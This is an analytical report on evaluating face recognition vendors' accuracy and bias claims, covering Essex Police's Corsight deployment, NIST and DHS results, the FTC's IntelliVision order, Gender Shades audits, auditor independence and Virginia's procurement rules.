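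Corsight had been advertising its fairness since the results came out. In July 2022, Weiss (2022) reported the company's claim that its algorithm had exactly the same false match rate for Black and White people, for both men and women. The rates that Essex later received were lower for Black men than for White men, and higher for Black women than for White women. If both sets of figures describe the same algorithm, as the dates suggest, the claim was wrong. The rates may have looked equal because all four round to 0.001 at three decimal places, but that is a guess. Corsight's chief privacy officer, Tony Porter, did stress that bias had not yet been "solved".

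That same month, Biometric Update reported that Corsight scored 20.63 on another NIST measure, the worst group's false match rate divided by the geometric mean. The best algorithm scored just over 6 and the worst more than 300. In a different announcement, covered in IFSEC Global's *Corsight AI reduces bias in its facial recognition technology*, Corsight highlighted a gap of only 10% between White and Black men. With so many measures and groups to choose from, many vendors can find a comparison on which they do well.

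The NIST figures also came from 1:1 comparisons, as NIST confirmed to Computer Weekly, whereas police cameras search a watchlist. To convert the figures into false alert rates, Essex Police would have needed to know whether Corsight's search compares a face with every record in turn. For algorithms that search in other ways, NIST advises measuring demographic differences in separate 1:N tests.

### The DHS rally

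The second result came from the DHS Biometric Technology Rally of September 2022, a test of 40 combinations of cameras and matching algorithms. IAPP's *Tests of biometric image systems show promise during DHS 'tech rally'* (2023) describes the participants as volunteers who had opted in. Corsight's algorithm identified 99.8% of them overall and more than 99.3% in every skin tone group.

These figures are excellent for an airport or an office entrance, but they poorly predicted the system's performance in Essex, where the Cambridge researchers measured 50.7%. They also cover only people the system was supposed to recognise. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch pointed out that DHS had not tested whether false positives differed between groups.

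Corsight's performance wasn't unique. NEC told Biometric Update that its algorithm had identified 99.8% of volunteers with three of the four cameras. Corsight nevertheless advertised itself as "#1" overall and for several demographic groups. When asked about the claim in 2023, DHS replied, "We do not know what this claim, being '#1' is referring to." It added that companies had to clear such claims with the department first.

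Computer Weekly put all these points to Corsight. A spokesperson called the facts "partial, manipulated and misleading" but did not identify any that were wrong. The spokesperson also said that numerous bodies, including NIST, had shown Corsight's algorithms to be the least biased in the industry.

### Was the tested version the one Essex bought?

The force's published assessment doesn't establish that the version it bought is the one that was tested. Jennings identifies the algorithm NIST tested as Corsight_003 but doesn't name the version the force bought. In the DHS rally the algorithm appeared under the alias "Tioga", and the force's account gives no version number. NPL later tested a product called Apollo 4, and neither NPL nor the force explains how it relates to Corsight_003.

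The tested and deployed algorithms were probably different, because about two years passed between the NIST test and the first deployment, and developers update their algorithms often. A newer version is usually more accurate, so the old results may well have understated how good the product was. But higher average accuracy doesn't guarantee smaller gaps between groups, which were what the force wanted to know about. As of May 2025, Corsight had not submitted a new algorithm to NIST since mid-2022, although most developers do so every year or two.

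The supplier changed the software again after the Cambridge results, so anyone relying on the Cambridge or NPL figures today would have to check again whether the version tested is the version in use.

### A threshold from another company's algorithm

Big Brother Watch obtained an earlier version of the equality assessment under freedom of information law. In it, the force promised to set the threshold "at 0.6 or above", on the grounds that false positives were equally common in all demographic groups at that level. NPL had found this for NeoFace V4, an NEC algorithm that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. Similarity scores have no common scale across algorithms, so the finding was not evidence about Corsight.

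Essex Police didn't even use the borrowed number. Jennings reports that every deployment has run at 55, which would be 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error seems to have done little harm, since the National Physical Laboratory later judged Corsight's software equitable at both 55 and 60, but the force couldn't have known that when it started scanning faces.

Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham, called the assessment "clearly inadequate" and a cut-and-paste exercise that relied exclusively on tests of other algorithms. She was right about the threshold, but the rest of her criticism is overstated, because the NIST and DHS results did concern Corsight's own algorithm, though they were poorly suited to the task.

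### The test with police officers

Essex Police also ran their own acceptance test on 23 and 24 July 2024. It covered ten areas, including recognition accuracy, lighting and weather, and performance under load. The participants were police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. The force concluded that the software was safe at a threshold of 45 because there were no false positives, but chose 55 to be more cautious.

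Such a test can show that the cameras work and the alerts arrive, but it is much weaker evidence about rare errors. Jennings doesn't state how many officers took part. If 50 of them walked past ten times each, and the walks were independent, a system with one false alert per 1,000 faces, the limit police guidance suggests, would still have a 61% chance of producing no false alerts in the test.

In NPL's later figures, the false positive rate at threshold 45 was about 1 in 8,300 for a watchlist of 1,800 photographs. The force's conclusion was therefore reasonable for short watchlists, even though its test barely supported it. With 18,000 photographs, the same threshold would produce a false alert for about one Black woman in 200, five times the suggested limit.

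In January 2025 the force said in response to a freedom of information request that it had neither carried out nor commissioned any "formal or detailed" testing. Big Brother Watch (2026) later accused it of taking the company's claims "at face value" and deploying "a system they had not even tested". The second charge is too strong given the July test, but there is no sign that the test was large enough to reveal differences between groups, which was the purpose of collecting the evidence.

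### The force's reply and the tests it obtained later

Essex Police replied that their contract required the supplier to ensure "sufficient testing" of the software against the performance promised in the tender. They also pointed to more than 50 deployments, in which the cameras had scanned 1.7 million faces and raised over 200 correct alerts and one false alert. They said the false alert came from a poor photograph on the watchlist and had nothing to do with bias.

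The live record is good evidence that false alerts were rare, and it deserves more weight than the 2022 figures. But it only became available after the force had bought and used the system, and it can't show how many wanted people the cameras missed. The contract term also has a weakness, because it leaves the seller to organise the tests used to decide whether the seller has kept its promises. The force did not explain why its assessment had cited another company's threshold.

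By then the force was already working with the University of Cambridge, and NPL had agreed to run a test. These studies gave Essex measurements it had lacked in 2024, of Corsight's software running a 1:N search on street video or in a real street. A spokesperson said in Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* that the force worked with the supplier on the software during the pause that followed the Cambridge results. If the force had commissioned the tests before signing the contract, it could have made that work a condition of the purchase.

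### Certificates as evidence of accuracy

The force also cites an ISO 42001 certificate to reassure the public. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, for example how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects problems. A company can do all of this well and still sell an algorithm that makes many errors, though these practices are sensible to expect of a supplier because a badly run company may well release a bad update. The certificate dates from March 2025, seven months after the first deployment, so it can't have informed the purchase.

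Jennings describes the accreditation as one achieved by the software, but the standard applies to the organisation. He also writes that the algorithm "passed" ISO/IEC 19795-1 in 2025. That standard has no pass mark for algorithms, so a test of a very poor algorithm could still follow it perfectly.

The force also lists an audit by BSI, a British standards and testing company. BSI's *Corsight AI is first biometric organization to undergo AI testing service* (2025) announces that Corsight's models and datasets are "performing as reported". An outside check of the company's figures could be valuable, but the announcement contains no error rates, so a buyer can't tell from it how well the models perform. One of the standards behind the service, which the force copied into its evidence, concerns medical images for 3D printing. This standard has no bearing on finding wanted people in Southend,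 and is probably included because BSI offers the service for many kinds of AI.

A press release can omit the conditions on the results of even a strong independent test. Corsight AI (2026) announced NPL's results under a headline about validation for "reliable and equitable" live face recognition. The headline did not mention that NPL's findings depended on the threshold and the length of the watchlist.

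### IntelliVision and "zero bias"

American regulators have treated unsupported claims of this kind as deceptive advertising. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, brought a case against IntelliVision, a Californian company whose face recognition software was used in home security products. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company's website claimed that the software had "zero gender or racial bias", had been trained on "millions of faces" and could not be fooled by a photograph or video. The company also told trade customers that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market.

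IntelliVision had submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. Customers could have seen from the public results that the algorithms' error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and that in December 2023 none of them was among the 100 best for false non-matches. The company had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people and used technology to make variants of those images. It had some tests of its protection against fakes, but they were too weak to support such an absolute claim and did not compare demographic groups.

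In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) supported the case against IntelliVision but declined to define bias as unequal error rates. He argued that "bias" has several possible meanings, including a developer's intentions or lack of care, and that a company that doesn't specify one must be able to support every reasonable reading. One such reading of "zero bias" is equal error rates, and IntelliVision's were unequal. Hardly any vendor could support the claim on that reading. A buyer who sees the phrase in a tender should disregard it and ask for the error rates.

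IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC made the order final in January 2025 by a vote of 5–0. For 20 years the company may not make claims about accuracy, bias or resistance to fakes without "competent and reliable testing", which means objective tests by qualified people using methods that experts generally accept. The order imposes no fine for the earlier claims, though each future breach may cost up to $51,744. It also sets no minimum accuracy, so the company may still sell mediocre software if it describes it honestly. The disputed claims had been online since late 2018, about six years before the order became final.

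### Clearview's panel

Some vendors arrange their own test and choose the people who judge it. Clearview AI sells police a search engine for faces, built from photographs it collected from the web. In October 2019 a panel rated it "100% accurate" in *Accuracy Test Report* (Lippman, Cassimatis and Renn, 2019). The panel said it had used the same basic method as the ACLU's test of Amazon's Rekognition. The software searched 2.8 billion images for 834 members of Congress and the Texas and California legislatures. The panel checked the two highest-ranked results for each legislator, and all of them showed the right person.

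Clearview's test resembled the ACLU's only superficially. The ACLU had searched for members of Congress among other people's arrest photographs, so every match was a false positive. Clearview's database contained the legislators, so its test showed whether the software could find people who were there. The ACLU's *Hey Clearview, Your Misleading PR Campaign Doesn’t Make Your Face Surveillance Product* objected mainly that nobody had tested what happens when police search for somebody who isn't in the database. The panel's perfect score therefore doesn't measure FPIR.

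Politicians are also unusually easy to find because the web has many good photographs of them. Some of the pictures the panel used may have been in the database, and the panel did not report removing copies. Even a much weaker algorithm could match a photograph to itself. The ACLU added that police often have far worse pictures than official portraits. The claim that accuracy was "consistent across all racial & demographic groups" did not include the number of people in any group. If a group had 40 members and no errors, its true error rate could still be as high as 7.5% by the rule of three.

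Haskins and Mac of BuzzFeed News found the report in a sales pitch to police in North Miami. Jonathan Lippman, a panellist and former chief judge of New York, told them that one of Clearview's founders had introduced him to the company. Another panellist, the AI researcher Nicholas Cassimatis, had met its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, through a mutual friend. Both said they had worked unpaid. None of the three panellists appeared to have expertise in face recognition. Unpaid panellists may be honest, but that doesn't help much if the test omits the most important type of error.

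Ton-That defended the test as harder than the ACLU's because the database was more than 100,000 times larger. The size made the search harder because a photograph of the right person had to rank above billions of others, but it also made the search easier because the database held many more photographs of each politician. Clearview removed the ACLU's name from its website in January 2020 after the ACLU complained, but in May its lawyer, Ekeland (2020), still sent the report to a US senator who had questioned the company.

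Clearview later entered NIST's tests and did well. In October 2021 its algorithm ranked 11th on mugshots and in the top five in every other category of the 1:1 test, according to Biometric Update. Input reported that it also placed in the top ten in a search test, with weaker results in a simulation of building access. The algorithm was probably good all along, but police in 2019 couldn't have known that from the panel's report, which would have looked much the same for a worse product.

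### A checklist for vendor reports

A buyer can send these questions to every bidder and compare the answers side by side.

| Item | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Which version did the laboratory test, which one is on offer, and what changed between them? |
| Date | When did the laboratory run the test? The publication date may be much later. |
| Task | Was it 1:1 or 1:N? If 1:N, how large was the database, and did the system apply a threshold or return a fixed number of candidates? |
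| Data | How many people and pictures were there, where did they come from, and could the developer have trained on them? |
| Threshold | At what setting does each error rate apply, and is that the setting on delivery? |
| Error rates by group | What are both kinds of error for each group, including combinations such as older women, and how many people and errors lie behind each rate? |
| Failures to process | How many people or pictures did the system fail to capture or enrol, and did the tester count them as errors? |
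| Who commissioned it | Who ordered the test, paid for it and chose the tester, and could the vendor have stopped publication? |
| Results left out | What other tests has the product been through in the past three years, including unpublished ones and those that went badly? |

It can be hard to tell who commissioned a test. Essex Police told Computer Weekly that they had commissioned both of their later studies, but NPL names the police's National Biometric Function as its customer. Either answer is reassuring here, because neither body sells the software.

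Omitted results are the hardest to discover, because the buyer doesn't know what to look for. Anyone can compare a vendor's scores on all the datasets and measures in NIST's public tables with the scores in its brochure. For private tests, the buyer can use the IntelliVision order as a model, described in the Federal Register's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). It requires the company to document anything that "calls into question or contradicts" its results, along with the number and source of the images and any technique used to alter them. The order's list doesn't expressly include the software version or the threshold, so a buyer who copies it should add both.

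Vendors may have fair reasons for not supplying some results. A confidentiality agreement with another customer can prevent them from sharing a field test, and a young company may not have many test results yet. The buyer should treat a missing result as unknown and, if it matters to the decision, have someone else measure it before signing.

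## Independent auditors: who appoints them, who pays and what they may see

A buyer who wants someone else to measure a system must decide who should do it. A report described as independent may come from a consultant hired by the vendor, a laboratory appointed by the buyer, or a researcher working uninvited. The table shows the usual terms, although a contract can change most of them.

| | Hired by the vendor | Appointed by the buyer or regulator | Uninvited outsider |
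|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | The vendor, in negotiation with the auditor | The buyer or regulator | The outsider, within the limits of what an ordinary customer can reach |
| Who pays? | The vendor | The buyer or regulator, sometimes from a fee it charges the vendor | A university, charity or newspaper, or the testers themselves |
| Who owns the report? | The vendor | The buyer or regulator | The outsider |
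| Who may publish it? | The vendor, in full or in part | The buyer or regulator | The outsider, at its own legal risk |

The common labels don't reliably separate these arrangements. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) calls an audit "second party" when a customer or its contractor conducts it, and "third party" when someone engaged as an independent examiner does. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses "second party" for contractors who work with the developer. The same consultant could therefore be given either label, so a buyer learns more from the contract than from the label.

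### How the terms affect the result

A vendor that sets the scope of an audit can keep the auditor away from the product's weaknesses, for example by ordering a 1:1 test of a system that police will use for 1:N searches. Payment has a subtler effect, because it can influence which results the auditor emphasises. The summary of a passport gate audit can give the false non-match rate (FNMR) or the share of genuine travellers the gate turned away, which is higher because it also counts failed captures. Both figures are correct, but an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to choose the lower one, which the client would prefer.

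A vendor that owns its audit reports can commission several tests and disclose only the passes. If a product has an even chance of passing each test, three independent tests will produce at least one pass 87.5% of the time. *Outsider Oversight* describes how HireVue, a company that sells software for assessing job applicants, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. Conflicting accounts of that audit followed, and Raji and colleagues conclude that a company can manipulate even a hired consultant's work if it controls what is published. Auditors who work unpaid, as Clearview's panel did, avoid depending on the vendor for money, but this doesn't stop the vendor from controlling publication.

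An auditor appointed by the buyer has less reason to please the vendor, but the buyer has interests of its own. A police force that has already announced a purchase will not welcome a bad result. It may also care more about missed suspects than about the people its cameras scan. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), given to the US Congress, describes a landlord in Brooklyn who wanted to install a face recognition entry system in two apartment buildings. Lawyers for 134 tenants opposed it. More than 90% of the residents were people of color, yet the landlord had not asked for error rates by group, and the vendor tried to reassure the tenants by saying that 40% of Fortune 100 companies used its technology. The tenants would have asked an auditor different questions than the landlord would. Public buyers can also keep quiet about a report they own, as British police chiefs did for over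 a year after learning that their database search was biased.

Outsiders have neither problem, but they can test only what they can reach. They therefore tend to test services anyone can buy online rather than the system in a police van, and to choose tasks that are easy to score. Testing a commercial service can breach its terms of use, and in the United States it may create a legal risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. Researchers who need publicity to have any effect also have a reason to emphasise the worst result.

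### Gender Shades and its sequel

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the most influential outside audit of face technology, examined three commercial services that guess whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. These services do not compare one face with another, so they have no false match rate (FMR). The researchers had found that two standard test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so they built a new collection from photographs of members of parliament, with a better balance of sexes and skin types. The services misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

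Buolamwini and Gebru borrowed their disclosure method from computer security, where researchers warn a company about a flaw before they publish it. In December 2017 they sent their paper, with the company names removed, to Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm behind Face++. They published the names the following February.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing*, adding Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates.

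| Company | Named in 2018? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. These reduced the error rate for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points and improved overall accuracy. But Amazon's service misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women. It misclassified only 1% of darker-skinned men and no lighter-skinned men, according to WHYY's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias*. Reporting results only by sex or only by skin type would therefore have hidden much of the problem.

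Raji and Buolamwini showed that by August 2018 the named companies had smaller gaps, while Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, had gaps like those of the named companies a year earlier. People often cite this as proof that named companies improved more than unnamed ones, which goes a little too far because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and they may have improved too. Publicity probably caused much of the named companies' improvement, since IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. Naming several competitors at once also made each worry about being the only one not to fix its product, a pressure that a confidential audit for a single buyer does not create.

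### Amazon's objections

Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, replied in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He objected mainly that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as sex, and that their results could not be used to judge facial recognition, which matches faces. He added that they had not stated their confidence threshold and had used an old version, since Amazon had made significant improvements that November. Amazon's own test of the new version, on more than 12,000 images from six ethnic groups, found no significant difference in how accurately it classified gender. *Note to Press* (2019), from the American technology think tank ITIF, also argued that the coverage confused two very different technologies.

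Buolamwini answered each point, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. She argued that errors in guessing a person's sex matter in their own right, because police can use that guess to narrow a search. She also said that customers may still run older versions, that a system can give a wrong answer a high confidence score, and that Amazon had not described the people in its test set well enough for anyone to judge the result. She added that both technologies have to detect a face first, and that many studies overlook this step because they count only detected faces. This last argument is sound, but *Actionable Auditing* had also left undetected faces out of its error rates.

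Wood was right that a service can be bad at guessing sex but good at matching faces. No buyer should use a gender classification test to choose a police system. But the suspicion that matching had similar problems was justified. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms and found that 1:1 false match rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for White ones, depending on the algorithm. *Outsider Oversight* points out that NIST's regular tests had not measured such differences before the *Gender Shades* audit. The audit's greatest service may have been prompting NIST to measure them.

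The error rate an audit reports can depend on who chooses which answers to count. IBM ran its own version of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, whereas the researchers counted every answer. A buyer who had seen only IBM's report would have thought the error rate for this group was about a fifth of what the researchers measured.

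### Improving only what the auditors test

Raji and Gebru soon became critics of audits like their own. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on 80 celebrities, using 20 photographs of each. Earlier audits had not covered Clarifai. The sample had 20 people for each combination of sex and lighter or darker skin. This table again shows the gap between the best and worst group, in percentage points.

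| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing sex | 0.25 | 0.5 | 19.1 |
| Guessing age to within 8 years | 29.5 | 29.1 | 11.2 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.9 | 6.7 | 10.5 |

The two companies that outsiders had publicly tested on guessing sex had almost closed that gap, but they had large gaps in guessing age, which nobody had publicly tested. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies fix what auditors publish and little else. The results fit that explanation, though Amazon's improvement may have begun with the November update, two months before *Actionable Auditing* appeared. The sample was also small, so failing to recognise just two of the 20 people in one group would by itself create a gap of 10 points. The celebrities' ages may explain part of the gap in guessing age, since the darker-skinned women were on average five years older than the lighter-skinned women.

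Raji and colleagues also warn that vendors can tune their systems to the audit set. Publishing the pictures lets other researchers check the work, but it also lets vendors train on them. Raji and colleagues expected their own test to become obsolete because its celebrity pictures came from a public collection.

The third is about the privacy of the people in the pictures. In response to criticism of its data, IBM assembled a more diverse collection from Flickr photographs without asking the people shown. A balanced test set also takes a larger share of the available pictures from groups that appear less often. The celebrity test used equal numbers from a collection with about 339,000 pictures of White people and 30,000 of Black people. On those counts, a picture of a Black person was about eleven times as likely to be chosen as one of a White person, although Raji and colleagues put the difference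 at only twofold. Using volunteers who give their consent avoids this problem, but recruiting them costs money.

Publicity can also make the next audit harder. In September 2019 IBM removed face recognition from its public service, and Kairos moved its service behind an expensive paywall. These changes may protect some users from a flawed product, but large customers could still be using the product even though outsiders can no longer test it.

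Raji and colleagues conclude that a benchmark audit can justify stopping a system's deployment but isn't enough on its own to justify deploying it. This makes sense because one bad result is enough to reveal a fault, but a good result doesn't show how the system performs on tasks or groups the audit didn't test.

### A test without hand-labelled pictures

Outsiders have since found a cheaper method that avoids some of these problems. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (Knott, Serna and colleagues, 2025) measured actual 1:1 matching by five cloud services: Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Luxand, Tencent and Verigram. NIST doesn't test cloud services directly, and outsiders can't check its secret test pictures for flaws.

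The tester starts with a list of names and searches the web for photographs published in the past year, which vendors are less likely to have trained on. Many of the results show somebody else, and the services under test do most of the sorting that a person would normally have to do. Suppose a search for one athlete returns 20 faces, of which 12 show the athlete and the other eight show eight different people. Each service compares every face with every other, which gives a 20 by 20 table of scores, rescaled so that a confident match is about 1 and a confident non-match about 0. The athlete's 12 faces all match one another and form a block of scores near 1.

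The tester finds the block by calculating the table's largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector. The eigenvalue is roughly the size of the block, 12 in this case, and the eigenvector shows which faces belong to it. The method drops a name if it finds no block larger than about four faces, or more than one such block. The services then vote on which faces show the athlete. With those labels, the tester can calculate each service's FNMR and FMR as usual.

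To check the automatic labels, one of the researchers spent 200 hours labelling the pictures by hand. The two sets of labels agreed for about 99.5% of the celebrity pictures and 97.8% of the athlete pictures. A full test takes between one day and four weeks. Luxand and Face++ were clearly less accurate than the other three. Amazon and Verigram, which were among the more accurate, had markedly higher error rates for Asian women among the celebrities, but there were only ten Asian women on that list. The athletes showed a different pattern, so Knott and colleagues sensibly assume that much of the difference comes from the pictures and not from the algorithms.

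They also repeated the test in 2024 and found that Amazon's service had become more accurate since 2022. To rule out easier pictures as the cause, they ran the newer service on the old pictures. The improvement remained, so Amazon had probably changed the model.

The services help to decide what the right answers are, so the test will miss any mistake they all make. It also discards hard cases, so it somewhat overstates accuracy. By the researchers' counts, it dropped 57% of the pictures that really showed the named athlete. It would not work for the blurred faces that detectives submit. The tester keeps no pictures, but still sends them to five companies without asking the people in them. The test is a good way for an outsider to catch a poor cloud service or notice an unannounced change, but it can't be used to examine a police watchlist search.

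### New York's compulsory audits

Outsiders will never get access to many of the systems governments use, so lawmakers have tried making audits compulsory. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer arranges the audit.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, reviewed audits conducted under New York City's law on AI hiring tools. They work for Eticas.ai, which sells audits and compliance software and would benefit from stricter rules, but readers can check most of their criticisms against the law. The law doesn't specify where the data must come from or how old it may be, and they suspect that some published audits used data from outside New York. It also lets auditors leave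 out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which could exclude Native Americans, who make up about 0.2% of the city's population.

The law requires only one measure, the impact ratio, which divides a group's selection rate by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7, below the usual benchmark of 0.8. The audit law lets the employer choose the auditor and supply the data, and it doesn't require any action if the ratio is low, so the employer can keep using the tool.

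Auditors also rely on data from the company they audit. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose that regulators examine a small random share of audited systems in depth, running the software themselves. That would deter cheating only if the penalty were severe. If a regulator rechecked 5% of systems each year, a company that cheated for five years would have a 77% chance of never being checked.

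### Proposals for better audits

*Outsider Oversight* compares audits in finance, health, environmental protection and other fields, and divides their design into five parts: what the auditor examines, how independent the auditor is, what access and legal protection they have, what professional standards apply, and what happens afterwards. In every field it surveys, auditors have some way to see confidential information, while outsiders who test AI products often struggle to get access. Raji and colleagues treat how auditors are selected and paid as central to their independence. The most direct way to secure that independence is for a public body to assign the auditor and pass on the fee, so that the audited company cannot pick a lenient auditor or drop a strict one.

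*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) recommends that the law require independent audits against clear standards and disclosure of the main findings so that others can review them. It also recommends that people know when an algorithm makes decisions about them, and that those most likely to be harmed take part in the audit. Auditors should consider real-world harm, and there should be a standard system for reporting incidents. The sixth recommendation is to evaluate the auditors themselves and perhaps accredit them. Laboratory accreditation already exists for some biometric tests, but a laboratory can be competent at measuring error rates without being independent of its client.

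Critics of face recognition also have doubts about formal standards. Written testimony to the House Oversight Committee warned of "checkbox certification", where a vendor uses a narrow standard to claim that its technology is safe and fair however it is used. Accreditation could make this worse if it kept out the academics and campaigners who first found the problems. A government can avoid that by reserving official audits for accredited auditors while protecting anyone who tests a product in good faith and publishes the result.

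Vendors and buyers object to the cost, because a field test with hundreds of recruits is expensive and small vendors could struggle to pay. But one audit can serve every buyer of the same version. If 40 police forces shared a £400,000 test, each would pay £10,000 (these figures are invented). If the fee were linked to sales, small vendors would pay less.

An auditor can measure error rates without seeing any source code, so trade secrets are a weaker objection than they seem. Vendors already give NIST working software for this purpose. Amazon objected instead that Rekognition could not be downloaded and that testing its parts in isolation would not reproduce what customers get. Auditors can test such a service over the internet, as Knott and colleagues did, but the company then sees the test pictures and could recognise the audit. Auditors should therefore use an ordinary customer account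 for part of the test and new pictures each time.

The security objection deserves more weight, because a detailed account of which masks fooled a camera would help impostors. The auditor can publish the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) for each type of fake, withhold the instructions for making the fakes, and give the vendor a fixed period to repair the fault, as Buolamwini and Gebru did.

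The shortage of expertise is the hardest to fix. *Who Audits the Auditors?* catalogues 438 people and 189 organisations that audit algorithms or do closely related work, but they cover algorithms of every kind, and probably few could run a large biometric test. Regulators are short of staff too. An American bill from 2022 would have given the Federal Trade Commission 75 new posts to cover algorithms in every industry. Whoever assigns auditors could at first have only two or three laboratories to choose from, so governments should limit full audits to systems that can seriously harm people.

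### Model terms for appointing an auditor

These terms suit a high-stakes purchase such as live police cameras. "The authority" is the buyer or, preferably, a regulator that doesn't use the system. The numbers are suggestions.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Appointment | The authority assigns the auditor from a list of qualified bodies. The vendor may object only on the ground of a specific conflict of interest. |
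| Payment | The vendor pays a fixed fee to the authority, which pays the auditor the same amount whatever the result. |
| Other work | The auditor does no other paid work for the vendor, its competitors or the operator for two years before and after the audit. A different auditor takes over after three audits. |
| Scope | The authority sets the error limits, groups and conditions before testing starts, after consulting the vendor, the operator and people the system will be used on. The auditor may spend up to 15% of the budget on tests of its own choice. |
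| Access | The vendor supplies the exact version on offer, and the operator supplies its settings, operating logs and a sample of its pictures. The auditor may interview staff, and may inspect source code only to explain a result that testing can't. |
| Test pictures | The auditor uses pictures of people who have agreed to this use, doesn't give the vendor copies to keep, and deletes them on an agreed date. If the test has to run on the vendor's computers, the vendor may not keep the pictures or train on them. |
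| Draft report | The vendor and operator have 20 working days to point out factual errors. The auditor decides what to change and publishes their comments with the report. |
| Publication | The auditor publishes the full results within 60 days of finishing, including failed and abandoned tests. It may withhold only source code, personal data and instructions for fooling the system. |
| Legal protection | The vendor and operator will not sue the auditor, or any outsider who tests the product lawfully and in good faith, for publishing accurate results. |
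| Consequences | If the system misses a limit, the operator may not use it until the vendor has corrected the fault and the system has passed a new test on different pictures. |
| Checks on the auditor | The authority has a second body repeat part of one audit in ten, chosen at random. |

Vendors will probably fight hardest over publication. A buyer who has to concede something should offer the vendor more time to repair faults before the report comes out, but keep the auditor's right to publish it.

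## Writing test requirements into purchasing rules

A vendor has the most reason to accept an auditor's terms before the buyer signs the contract, so test requirements belong in the purchasing rules. The rules have to specify what the test covers, who runs it, what data it uses, what result counts as a pass and what happens after a failure. Virginia's legislature tried to cover all five points in three sentences.

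### Virginia's clause

The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022) let police use face recognition for 14 purposes, such as identifying a suspect or a missing person, if the state's purchasing division had approved the software. The table lists the conditions for approval.

| Part of the clause | Virginia's rule | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the test | The algorithm | Whether the product police run contains the version NIST tested |
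| Tester | NIST, in its Face Recognition Vendor Test | Which algorithm the vendor submits, and how often |
| Data | "one or more datasets relevant to the application" | Which datasets are relevant, and how many others the algorithm may fail |
| Pass mark | At least 98% true positives, and "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender | How many false positives the algorithm may produce, and how small "minimal" is |
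| Consequence | No approval without a NIST evaluation, and new evidence from vendors every year | What happens when an approved vendor no longer meets the mark |

The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* made it a misdemeanour for a police operator to run an unauthorised search, and required dismissal for a second violation. It set no penalty for a vendor whose software fell below the required standard.

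The clause expired on 1 July 2026, when the whole act lapsed, according to the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026). The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* shows that an older rule has returned for campus police, who may not buy face recognition unless a statute expressly allows it. The older rule never covered the State Police, so they now appear to be subject to neither the testing requirement nor the ban, although the act was meant to add safeguards. Anyone who gives a testing rule an expiry date should check which rules will apply after it lapses.

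### What the state accepted as a pass

The purchasing division had to turn the clause into a test it could apply. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) required "at least 98 percent true positives across at least 5 datasets" in NIST's 1:1 evaluation, or the same score on three datasets in the 1:N evaluation. The law required only one dataset, so the directive was stricter in that respect. But it allowed software to qualify for police searches, which are 1:N, on 1:1 results alone.

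An algorithm that accepts 98% of genuine pairs at a threshold where its false match rate is one in a million has the required score. But if police search a database of a million photographs at that threshold, and the comparisons are independent, about 63% of searches for people who aren't in the database will return a stranger's photograph. The directive repeated the law's condition that the datasets be relevant, so an official could have refused to count a set of visa photographs, but it didn't list which datasets were relevant.

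The heading of the approved list contains the unexplained note "R=1, T=0". In NIST's notation, this means a 1:N search succeeds if the right person ranks first, with the threshold set to zero. That is a sensible measure for detectives who look through a list of candidates, but it doesn't limit false positives.

The second condition doesn't seem to have excluded many algorithms either. The approved list included corsight-003, apparently the algorithm whose NIST results Essex Police received. In NIST's comparison of 50 groups, Corsight's highest false match rate was 113 times its lowest. Some of that gap may come from age, which Virginia's law didn't mention. But if a ratio of 113 counts as minimal, vendors can't easily tell what ratio would be too high.

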